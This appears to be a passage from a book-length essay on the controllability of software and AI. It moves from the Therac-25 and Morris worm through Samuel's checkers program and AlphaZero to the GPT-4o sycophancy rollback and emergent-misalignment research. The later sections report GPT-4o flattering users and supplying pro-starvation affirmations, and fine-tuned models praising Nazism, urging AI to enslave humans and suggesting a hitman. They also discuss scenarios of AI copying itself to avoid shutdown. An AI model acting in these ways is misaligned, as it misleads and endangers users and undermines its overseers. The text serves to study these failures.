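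Nobody had been hurt, because the Therac-20 had interlocks, devices that physically block an action unless conditions are safe. Its protective circuits worked independently of the computer and kept the beam off. AECL left many of these safeguards out of the Therac-25 and used software checks instead.

An independent interlock helps because the software and the interlock must both fail before a patient is hurt. Suppose the software sends a dangerous command once in 10,000 treatments, and the interlock fails to block one such command in 10,000. If the failures are unrelated, a patient gets hurt once in 100 million treatments. Software that checks its own work offers much less protection, since one programming mistake can also disable the check, as the counter fault did in Yakima.

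AECL had analysed the machine's safety in March 1983 but left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without giving a reason. Leveson thinks the company confused reliability with safety. The software was very reliable, having worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, but it still wasn't safe enough.

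### Why AECL denied the fault

The first patient, in Marietta, told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could produce an electron beam without spreading it out, and engineers called back three days later to say it could not.

AECL had some honest reasons for believing this. The dose sensors could not accurately measure such an intense beam, so they indicated a low dose when the real one was enormous. The computer had too little memory to keep a proper record of its operations. Engineers tried and failed to reproduce the Hamilton accident and the first Tyler accident.

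AECL also looked for broken parts first. After the Hamilton accident, it suspected a faulty switch on the turntable, though it could never make the switch fail. It redesigned the switch system and announced that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. Leveson and Turner call this claim exaggerated, given that AECL admitted it was not sure what had caused the accident.

When a patient in Yakima developed a striped burn in December 1985, the staff wrongly ruled out the machine, partly because AECL had given them this figure for how much safer it now was. They X-rayed the woman's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes, but the wires did not match.

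Some of what AECL told hospitals is harder to excuse. In February 1986 it wrote to Yakima that there had apparently been no similar injuries to other patients, although it knew about the Hamilton accident and had received notice of the Marietta patient's lawsuit. Hager recalled that AECL staff told him much the same after the first Tyler accident. The surviving documents don't establish whether anyone meant to deceive. They suggest that the company had no working system for following up reports, so the people answering one hospital may not have known what another had reported.

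American rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Each hospital saw one or two unexplained burns, and the manufacturer said the machine could not have caused them. Similar trust in a computer system did much wider damage in the British Post Office's Horizon scandal.

### How the machine became safe

AECL's first remedy, in April 1986, was a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and tape its contacts open so that operators could not go back and edit. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the danger and demanded a full plan of repairs. AECL sent a plan in June, and it went through five revisions.

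In November 1985, before anyone had died, Canadian officials asked AECL to make dose errors force a complete reset, instead of letting the operator press "P" to continue, and to add an independent sensor to the turntable. AECL cut the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three and did not install the sensor.

American and Canadian regulators did not have AECL advise hospitals to stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment until February 1987, after the last accident and twenty months after the first overdose. There were only eleven of the machines in the world, and staff knew where each one was and could have unplugged it. The delay came from people's failure to recognise the problem and act on it.

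The final plan for fixing the Therac-25 contained more than twenty changes. A new circuit shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software did, and an independent sensor monitored the turntable. Users pushed for several of the changes, and Leveson and Turner report that at one meeting, hospitals, regulators and the company agreed on a list of priorities in a day. Ed Miller of the FDA wrote that he could not be certain the software was free of dangerous faults, but was confident that the new safeguards would prevent catastrophic results if any remained.

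### One time in seven

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network. Radware's *Morris Worm* reports that he said he wanted to measure the size of the early internet. This did not require damaging anything, and the worm worked best if nobody noticed it.

Each running copy of the worm uses memory and processing time. One copy is hardly noticeable, but dozens can bring a computer to a standstill. Morris therefore made the worm check whether a computer already had a copy and, if so, move on. eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* recounts from court documents that he then worried administrators could program healthy computers to report that they already had the worm. He therefore had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven.

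A simplified calculation shows why this went wrong. Suppose that every computer on the network already has the worm, and that in each round every copy tries to spread to one other machine. Without the extra rule there would be no new copies. With it, N copies produce N/7 more:

N → N + N/7 = (8/7)N

The rule slowed the growth, but the number of copies would still double about every five rounds. An average machine would have about 14 copies after 20 rounds and nearly 800 after 50, though the computers would slow to a crawl long before that.

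Morris expected routine shutdowns, every week or two, to clear away surplus copies of the worm. The federal appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991 found that he had underestimated how often the worm would try the same computer. If he had set it to reinfect a computer only one time in 10,000, copies would have built up slowly enough that ordinary restarts might have kept their number down.

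The usual estimate is that the worm reached 6,000 machines, around 10 per cent of the 60,000 on the network (Radware). Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, also put the network at 60,000 computers, so the main doubt is about the 10 per cent. Orman (2003), in *The Morris Worm*, says it reached at least one computer in 20, which would be 3,000 or more. Paul Graham, a programmer and friend of Morris, has written that he was there when someone came up with 6,000 by guessing both the size of the network and the share infected. Nobody could count properly afterwards because restarting a computer erased the evidence. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, says only that the worm spread to thousands of machines, which is as much as the evidence supports.

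Restarting a machine removed the worm, but the machine could catch it again until someone closed the weaknesses that let it in. Teams at Berkeley and MIT captured copies, worked out what the code did and sent out fixes. Many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which, according to Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20*, cut off the main channel for co-ordinating the recovery. Morris himself asked a friend to send out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so congested that they arrived too late to help. Administrators spent at least a day fighting the outbreak, and disruption continued for many days at some sites.

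### A worm its makers abandoned

Other worms have lasted far longer. In 2020, hackers whom security researchers link to China released a version of the spying program PlugX that could copy itself onto USB sticks. They later abandoned the internet address from which they controlled it. The French security company Sekoia took over the address for seven dollars in September 2023 and found that infected computers were still contacting it from between 90,000 and 100,000 internet addresses each day. Sekoia counted about 2.5 million addresses over six months. The number of infected computers is uncertain because a computer's address can change over time and many computers can share one.

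PlugX included a command that made it delete itself. Sekoia did not want to alter other people's computers without legal authority, so it offered the method to governments. France began a clean-up in July 2024, and in January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had removed PlugX from about 4,200 American computers. But a clean-up over the internet can't reach an infected USB stick that isn't plugged in, and plugging it in later could start the spread again.

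### Reading the code and repairing it

Neither AECL nor Morris intended the harm their software caused. In both cases, people eventually traced it to specific rules in the code: a flag cleared too early, a counter stored in too little memory, and a one-in-seven reinfection ratio. Setting the counter, Class3, to a fixed nonzero value kept it from overflowing to zero. Engineers usually can't correct a trained model by changing a line of code in this way.

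This difference is easy to overstate, because reading a program can explain a failure after somebody knows where to look but may not establish in advance that the program is safe. *Therac-25 software development and design*, a sidebar to the 1993 investigation, reports that one person wrote the code over several years in assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions, and left very little documentation. A consultant later inspected the parts that controlled beam energy and scanning and found no faulty path through them. But the code was so complex that the inspection could not give much confidence in it, and AECL fitted independent interlocks there as well. Leveson and Turner could connect only three of the six accidents to particular faults.

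A lasting repair also leaves other faults in place. Leveson and Turner warn that "there will always be another bug" and that fixing each flaw as it appeared had not made the Therac-25 safe. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, adds that nearly all accidents involving software have come from flawed requirements, where the program did what its designers had specified but they had specified the wrong thing. She also notes that similar radiation overdoses continued for decades. Faulty requirements resemble misalignment in AI, but people can read and rewrite the requirements for a written program.

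These programs also had a fixed set of actions. When hospitals disabled the up-arrow key, the Therac-25 did not find another way to accept a quick edit. The Morris worm is a harder case because its one-in-seven rule was a defence against people who tried to stop it, but Morris had thought of that defence before he released the worm. When administrators closed the weaknesses it relied on, the worm could not find new ones, so a corrected computer stayed protected unless somebody wrote a new version.

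A program with a fixed set of actions can still do unlimited damage. If software could launch nuclear weapons without human approval, a fault as simple as the one in the Yakima counter could cause an irreversible catastrophe. People would have created that danger by connecting the software to the weapons, and they could remove it by requiring approval or installing an independent lock. Part of the fear about advanced AI is that it could gain access to dangerous things that nobody had connected it to, or find a way around the lock.

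### Are worms already beyond control?

PlugX seems to undermine the claim that people can control ordinary software. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023) calls control of software "an old and unsolved problem" and gives computer worms as an example. If civilisation has carried on despite decades of uncontrolled software, perhaps AI that escaped control would be a similar nuisance.

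They are right about the worms. Nobody can find and stop every copy of PlugX, but this has not reduced humanity's control of its future. The remaining copies run the same code as in 2020, and cleaning a computer and keeping infected USB sticks away from it gets rid of the worm. It persists because many people don't know they have it or don't bother to remove it.

A better version of the objection would count the people who wrote the worm as part of the system. Criminals and spies study new defences and write new programs to get past them, so malicious software as a whole does adapt, and defenders have never permanently stopped it. But the adaptation comes from people, who can lose interest, as the makers of this version of PlugX apparently did, or be arrested.

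Bengio and colleagues are worried about software that could also do the work of a worm's human authors. They suggest that future AI systems might copy themselves across servers as worms do, and use skills in hacking, persuasion and planning to avoid being stopped. The history of worms shows that a program needs no intelligence to survive for years after people want it gone, which supports part of this concern. It is weaker evidence that an advanced AI system could hide so easily. The PlugX worm fits on a USB stick and runs unnoticed on an office computer, whereas the most capable AI models need expensive specialised chips and a great deal of electricity.

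## Programs that beat their makers at one game: checkers in 1959, chess and Go in 2017

The Morris worm could not get better at spreading. Almost thirty years before its release, IBM already had a program that improved with practice, though it only played checkers. Arthur Samuel wrote it in his spare time. In 1955 he finished a first version that could learn, and he demonstrated it on television in February 1956. In his 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, he claimed that in 8 or 10 hours of play a computer can learn to play better than the person who programmed it.

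These game programs have two of the properties that make people uneasy about advanced AI. Nobody wrote down how they should play, and the best of them beat every human. They lack nearly all the other properties, so they are a good test of how much those two matter alone.

### Scoring a position

A perfect player could follow every line of play to the end of the game. Samuel estimated that this would mean exploring about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, which would take 10²¹ centuries even at three choices every billionth of a second. His program usually had about 30 seconds, so it looked a few moves ahead and estimated how good each resulting position was. It normally looked at least three moves ahead, and sometimes as many as twenty if captures were pending.

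The program also had to allow for the opponent's reply. Suppose one move could lead to a position worth +15 or −5, depending on the reply, and another to a position worth +7 or +3. The first move offers the best outcome, but a good opponent would choose the reply that led to −5. The program would therefore choose the second move, whose worst outcome was +3.

Each estimate was a weighted sum, like the score in the spam filter. Samuel supplied the features, which compared the two sides on such things as pieces, room to move and control of the centre. A king counted for 3 and an ordinary piece, called a man, for 2. Say the machine has seven men and two kings, worth 20, against eight men and one king, worth 19, so it leads by 1. It can move safely to three more squares than its opponent can, but it has two fewer men in the centre. With weights of 64, 8 and 16, which are made up for this example,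 the score is

64 × 1 + 8 × 3 + 16 × (−2) = 56

A positive score means the position favours the machine. If the weight for the centre were 64 instead of 16, the same position would score −40 and the program would try to avoid it. How well the program played therefore depended heavily on its weights.

### Learning without an answer sheet

The spam filter learned from emails that people had already labelled, but nobody could tell Samuel's program what a checkers position was worth, so Samuel used the program's own look-ahead to correct its scores. A score that takes the next few moves into account is usually more accurate than one based on the current board alone, because it picks up upcoming captures. If the program scored a position at 56 and its look-ahead a turn later gave 90, the first score had probably been too low. The features that had counted in the program's favour then needed more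 weight, and those that had counted against it needed less.

The program had 38 features to choose from besides the piece count, and it used 16 at a time. It regularly dropped one that was proving a poor guide and tried another. To practise, it played against itself as two players, which Samuel called Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights during a game, while Beta kept the same ones throughout. When Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. When Alpha had collected three black marks for losing, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to move it away from a poor way of playing.

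Samuel's checkers program set its own weights for the features of a position. After 42 games in one series of tests, the largest weight was 262,144, for a feature that combined room to move with control of the centre. The weight for threatening a capture was 32, after 442 adjustments.

Samuel did make it a fixed rule that the checkers program treat having more pieces than its opponent as good. With that rule reversed, he noted, it would play "give-away" checkers, and practice would only make it better at giving pieces away.

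The piece count also kept the program from learning useless scores. Because the program learned from its own scores, it could have made them perfectly consistent by scoring every position on something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. Each score would then have correctly predicted later ones without helping the program play well. Including the number of pieces prevented this, because that number changes during a game and is related to winning.

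Alpha played extremely badly in its first seven games. By games 15 to 21, some fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable". By the 28th game it was approaching the standard of a better-than-average player, but it still had not learned how to use two kings to beat a single king in a corner.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that the program took 10 to 20 hours to overtake Samuel, who put it at 8 or 10. At 30 seconds a move, 28 games of average length would take about 16 hours, so the two men may have had different stages of the learning in mind. Outplaying Samuel was a fairly modest feat. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) describes a greatly improved version that still could not outplay checkers masters.

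### Lovelace's engine and Turing's surprise

People were arguing about whether a machine can exceed its instructions before electronic computers existed. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

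Alan Turing replied to Lovelace in a 1950 paper on whether machines can think. He recast her remark as the claim that a machine can never take people by surprise, and answered that machines often surprised him because he did his own calculations in a hurry and got them wrong. This reply is weak, because even a pocket calculator can surprise someone who is bad at arithmetic. Later in the paper he suggested a better reply, that a machine could learn much as a child does, and its teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside it.

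Delacroix (2021) points out in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality* that Lovelace never mentioned surprise. Even a rainbow can surprise people without originating anything, and an original artist may surprise no one. In her account, originating something means interpreting people's shared expectations and challenging them in a way that others can still understand. She concludes that Lovelace was still right about the learning machines of 2021.

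That may be a fair account of art, but a machine can do unexpected harm without originating anything. The Therac-25's faulty counter surprised its makers without being creative. Turing was wrong to treat surprise as an answer to Lovelace, but surprise matters more than originality for keeping a machine under control, because people find it hard to prevent what they have not foreseen.

Samuel knew how to order a computer to adjust its weights, but not how to order it to play better than he could. Lovelace's sentence is therefore true of his learning procedure but not of the play it produced. She could hardly have had this distinction in mind, since no machine in her time could learn.

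### Wiener's warning and Samuel's refutation

In an article adapted from a lecture he gave in December 1959, Wiener argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers" and could be dangerous as a result. His main example was the checkers program. He was arguing against a popular form of Lovelace's view. People said that nothing could come out of a machine that had not been put into it, and inferred that a machine must always remain under its makers' control.

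Wiener allowed that people might in principle come to understand any machine they built, but argued that they might do so too late. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall, even if he could later explain what the car did. Likewise, a machine that acts faster than people can follow might finish before anyone knew there was a reason to stop it. Its makers would therefore have to give it the right purpose at the start, and not what Wiener called "a colorful imitation of it".

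His examples of a wrong purpose are still good. A bottle factory run for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles that can't be sold. A more serious example was a learning machine that controlled nuclear weapons. It would have to practise on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country.

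Samuel published a refutation in *Science* that September. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that it has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, it outputs nothing that was not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from these by the programmer's rules. This was close to the standard view. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Burck (1964) wrote in *Fortune* that a computer's conclusions were the logical consequences of its data and program.

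Samuel was right about where the program's behaviour came from. Every weight came from rules he had written and games those rules had produced, and he had chosen its aim of keeping more pieces than the opponent. He was also right to dismiss the idea that magic or a will was involved, but Wiener's argument about the bottle factory depends on neither. Wiener made his case easier to attack by comparing intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who came to dominate their Roman masters. Unlike the checkers program, the slaves had wishes of their own before anyone bought them.

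But behaviour can derive from a programmer's intentions without the programmer approving of it. The trick of counting squares would also have followed from Samuel's rules, and he had to spot and block it. Such cases aren't malfunctions either, because the computer is working correctly.

Wiener had the better argument about foresight, but he exaggerated what had already happened when he wrote that learning machines "most definitely" escape from the completely effective control of the person who made them. Samuel could not predict every move his checkers program would make, but he had the abilities that matter for controlling a system. He could print out its weights, switch off the learning, or return it to an earlier state by hand.

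The owner of the bottle factory in Wiener's story finds out six months late. He had plenty of time to check the warehouse, so the machine's speed does not explain what went wrong. Wiener came close to admitting this in a U.S. News & World Report interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, where he called the danger of machines getting the upper hand "essentially intellectual laziness". Inattentive owners are a separate problem from fast machines, and better attention alone would not solve the problem of speed.

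Neither man persuaded the other, and Wiener died in 1964. In comments drafted for a mathematician, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and accused people who shared them of blaming the computer for human failings. Two decades without a disaster supported his view. But he also wrote that Wiener had been complacent in 1952 because Wiener believed computers would always be severely limited, and that those limits had since shrunk dramatically. If he was right about Wiener, some of the reassurance Samuel could draw from the record also depended on the machines' limits. The checkers program was safe partly because it was weak, so the obvious test of Samuel's view was a learning program that nobody could beat.

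### AlphaZero

Wiener reported that some of his friends expected master-level chess programs within 10 to 25 years. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue and its successors still worked much as Samuel's program had. Stockfish, which won a leading computer championship in 2016, looked ahead and scored each position with a weighted sum of features that people had defined, such as pawn structure and king safety.

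AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, did not use those features. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned from the rules alone by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate and no advice about what makes a good position.

AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the result, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and 1 a win. A search then tries out continuations, giving priority to moves that look probable and promising and to those it has seldom tried. The more the search explores a move, the higher the new probability it gives that move. These new probabilities are usually better than the network's.

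The network starts with random numbers, and at first the play is random too. After each game, training adjusts the parameters to reduce a penalty. Leaving out a term that discourages very large parameters, the penalty for one position is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the actual result, v is the network's estimate of it, p is the network's probability for a move, and π is the search's probability for the same move. The symbol Σ means the sum over all moves.

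If the network estimated 0.2 in a game it went on to win, the first part is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. In a position with only two moves, the network might give them 90 and 10 per cent, and the search, after looking further ahead, might give them 40 and 60. The second part would then be about 1.42, and it would fall to 0.67 if the network gave the same percentages as the search. Training therefore moves the network's percentages towards those of the search. The next search starts from better guesses and can produce still better percentages.

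This resembles Samuel's use of look-ahead to train his program. The main improvement is that AlphaZero also learned from who won, which the rules decide. Counting squares could not have made its estimates come true, so nobody had to specify that pieces are worth having.

| Game | Training time before it overtook an earlier program | Opponent in a 100-game match | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
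| Chess | 4 hours (Stockfish) | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

The training times were short partly because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games. Four hours of chess training would have taken one chip 20,000 hours, or more than two years. Samuel had a single IBM 704. The match results also depend on the equipment, because AlphaZero ran on four specialised chips while Stockfish and Elmo ran on ordinary processors. The opponents in the table were all programs, but Silver and colleagues could call AlphaZero's play superhuman because the programs it beat were already stronger than people.

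AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while searching about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Its advantage was in choosing which positions to examine. It made those choices using its network's parameters, which no programmer had written.

DeepMind used the same method and almost the same settings for all three games, but trained a separate network for each, so each finished program was skilled at only one game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

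### Why AlphaZero's skill stayed on the board

Anyone could have stopped AlphaZero by turning off the computer, even though it seems to have met Wiener's conditions for danger. It played far better than its designers and worked faster than anyone could follow, and nobody could read its strategy from its parameters as Samuel could read his program's strategy from its 16 weights. Those conditions therefore do not seem to be enough to make a program hard to control.

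One reason is that the network's only input was the state of a game. That input contained no information about the computer the network ran on, the people who owned the computer or the possibility that they might turn it off. The program could calculate many chess moves ahead because it had the exact rules, which specify what every move does. No comparable rules exist for predicting what a company's staff will do when they find a strange program on their computers.

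AlphaZero could also do nothing except play. Each of its outputs became a legal move or an estimate of the game's result, so it could not have produced a plan for acquiring more computers, even by accident. The Morris worm was far simpler but had more influence over the outside world, because its instructions could open connections to other machines.

Finally, AlphaZero had no incentive to keep itself running. Its training rewarded results within a game, which did not include being switched off. It played chess at a superhuman level without resisting being switched off, breaking into other machines or copying itself. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a chess-playing robot might do all three anyway, because they would help it win more games.

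That does not refute Omohundro, who was imagining a robot that understood its situation and could act on it. On the board, AlphaZero did behave somewhat as he expected. It protected its king and fought for space because doing so helped it win, though nobody had told it to value either. When an opponent blocked one plan, it found another. A learned system can therefore seek useful advantages and adapt to opposition. AlphaZero did both with great skill, but only against threats that could appear on the board.

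Game programs have had some influence beyond the board through the people who study them. In 2016 an earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo, played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that no expert had anticipated. Delacroix notes that this move, the 37th of the game, made experts rethink their understanding of Go, and she credits them with seeing what it meant. The change depended on their judgement, and they could have ignored the move.

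AlphaZero gives some support to people who worry about AI, because it passed human ability in less than a day of training without any human examples. If training could do the same for business, hacking or politics, people might have little warning. Samuel explained in 1959 that games were easier because they have definite rules and a definite goal, while many problems of economic importance do not have definite rules. AlphaZero could also practise as much as needed without risk, and its training worked through almost three billion positions. A diplomat or a company director cannot lose a million times to find out what works. Tasks that a computer can set and mark by itself, such as writing software that has to pass a test, are more like games.

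AlphaZero learned to play at a superhuman level, but this did not reduce anyone's control over it or anything else. To threaten humanity's control of its future, an AI would also need general capability and some means of acting on the world. Mastering a hundred more board games would provide neither. The relevant skills are those people use to stay in charge, such as writing software, managing money and persuading one another.

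## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: behaviour that nobody wrote

AlphaZero's developers could score its chess games by the rules, which decide who has won. No rule decides whether a chatbot has given good advice, so its developers have to make up a score from whatever evidence they can collect. Training then makes high-scoring answers more probable. In April 2025 OpenAI changed the score for GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

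OpenAI explained the episode briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* at the end of April and more fully in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May. Sycophancy here means flattering people or agreeing with them whether or not they are right.

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April. It finished the release the next day. By Sunday it knew that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

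OpenAI admitted that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated going hungry, and ChatGPT supplied them.

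### A new signal in the score

OpenAI's score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

The April update combined several changes involving user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This was sensible, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also reward answers for agreeing with them, and sycophantic answers benefit from such quirks, as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out.

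Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a poor business plan. (The figures here are invented, since OpenAI did not give its own.) The main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while the thumbs signal gives the frank answer 4 and the flattering one 9. If the main signal counts for 80 per cent of the score, the frank answer wins:

frank: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2

flattering: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.8

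If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 7 to 6, even though neither signal's score for either answer has changed and nobody has asked for flattery. Training then makes flattery more likely in other conversations too, including ones that no user rated.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part".

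### Good results and an uneasy feeling

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly" off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

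The trial with users was unlikely to catch the fault because it measured whether the model pleased people, which is largely what the new reward signal had trained it to do.

### Why OpenAI could not patch it

AECL's engineers fixed one fatal fault in the Therac-25 by changing how the program set a single variable. OpenAI had nothing comparable to change. As far as its accounts show, the programs that counted the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, calculated the scores and adjusted the parameters all worked as intended. The mistake was arguably the decision about how much each reward signal should count, but correcting it would not have changed the model already in use, because reward signals affect the parameters only during training. The flattery came from the parameters, and nobody knew which of them to edit.

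The new system prompt helped quickly, and OpenAI hoped it would remove much of the harm, but a system prompt is only more text for the model to respond to. Restoring the old parameters brought back the old behaviour. For a lasting improvement, the company planned to give users' long-term satisfaction more weight in training and to test future versions for sycophancy before release.

Companies routinely restore earlier versions of ordinary software too, but they can then fix the faulty line of code and release the rest of the update unchanged. OpenAI could form a hypothesis about which parts of the update had mattered, but to test it, the company would have to train a model again and examine how it behaved.

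### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

In hindsight, it is easy to see why rewarding approval produced flattery. But training can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection with the examples. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., Nature, 2026) describes one such case, first reported in February 2025.

Researchers gave GPT-4o extra training, known as fine-tuning, on 6,000 programming requests. Each was paired with an answer containing only code with a security hole, with no comment or warning. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code copies it but also gives everyone who uses the computer permission to change the copy. After this training, as expected, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time in response to similar requests.

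The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harmfulness, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or called for AI to enslave humans, and one advised a user who was tired of her husband to consider hiring a hitman. The rate was about 50 per cent for GPT-4.1, a newer model, and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

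They also trained three sets of models for comparison. One set learned from secure code and another from examples of complying with harmful requests. The third learned from the same insecure code, but in its examples the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. None of the three sets showed similar broad misalignment.

The third comparison is the most informative because the code was identical and only the request had changed. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind an answer made the difference. In the human writing that a model learns from, someone who secretly puts security holes in other people's software probably behaves badly in other ways too, unlike a teacher who demonstrates a hole. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not prove it.

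The 20 per cent figure comes from questions chosen because they might bring out bad answers, and Betley and colleagues say their tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that such rates depend on the judge, the cut-off score and the questions, and that models with similar rates can misbehave in quite different ways. It still found that the rates reflect the overall size of the effect reasonably well.

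### Causes and cures

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. It also appeared when they rewarded a model for being wrong without showing it any bad answers. They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, from its original training text. Strengthening a villain makes the model more likely to write insecure code, and also more likely to behave like that villain in other ways.

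They also found that fine-tuning the misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 pieces of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5 per cent, even though the advice had nothing to do with code. But on a broader set of tests, some of the bad behaviour remained above its level before the model became misaligned. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

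In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) show that a developer could easily mistake an effect of answer length for a quick cure for misalignment. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then sound advice, then risky advice again. Forty examples of sound advice seemed to cure it, and the second round of risky advice hardly affected it. They then noticed that the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a model that had recovered could become misaligned again. Wang and colleagues' result may still hold, because they used different data and this study tested only one fairly small model.

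Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the explanation based on characters. Before the harmful training, they measured how similar a model's internal activity on a given question was to its activity on the training examples. The closer the match, the more harmful the answers to that question tended to be after training. The correlation between dissimilarity and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and data, where −1 would be a perfect correlation. Changing only the format of the training examples, from advice to code or the reverse, roughly halved the effect.

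If they are right, the effect is less mysterious, and developers could predict which subjects a bad batch of examples would affect. But earlier researchers had shown that the datasets in the main experiment cause the problem. The experiment did not test the harder task of identifying a harmful dataset before anyone has trained on it.

### Reading the numbers instead of the code

The lack of a faulty line of code would matter less if researchers could read a model's parameters as programmers read source code. Interpretability researchers are trying to make this possible, and have already found internal features for concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

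In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models whose parameters are public, comparing each model's internal activity before and after harmful fine-tuning. Features connected with sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger, and those connected with safety and with being an assistant became weaker.

This comparison shows only that the features changed along with the behaviour, so the researchers also altered individual features directly. When they strengthened them in a well-behaved model, up to 62 per cent of its answers became misaligned. When they adjusted them in a misaligned model, its rate of misaligned answers fell nearly to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

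This is fairly close to debugging. The researchers found something inside the model that affected the fault, changed it and saw the behaviour change. They also found a possible source, villains in the training text, but this does not establish that removing them would prevent the problem.

The method has serious limits, however. Li and colleagues extracted a similar internal pattern, a "misalignment direction", from a model trained on insecure code. When they removed that direction from a copy of the same model that had learned from bad medical advice, its misaligned answers became more frequent. Removing the direction found in the medical model itself reduced them. An engineer can usually work out what deleting a faulty line of code will do, but here the same kind of edit helped in one case and did harm in another.

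Wang and colleagues add that their search was relatively easy because they already knew what misbehaviour they were looking for, could produce it at will and had only a short period of extra training to examine. An investigator checking a new model for unknown faults would have none of these advantages. Their method may still be useful as an early warning. When only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, a feature they call the "toxic persona" was already noticeably more active, although the model gave no misaligned answers in their tests.

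Researchers can therefore recognise and adjust some patterns inside a model, but they cannot read through it and work out everything it might do. Reading the code of a complicated program does not guarantee that either, but a programmer can at least see every instruction and what it means. Researchers still have no agreed description of most of what happens inside a large model.

### Is it a bug?

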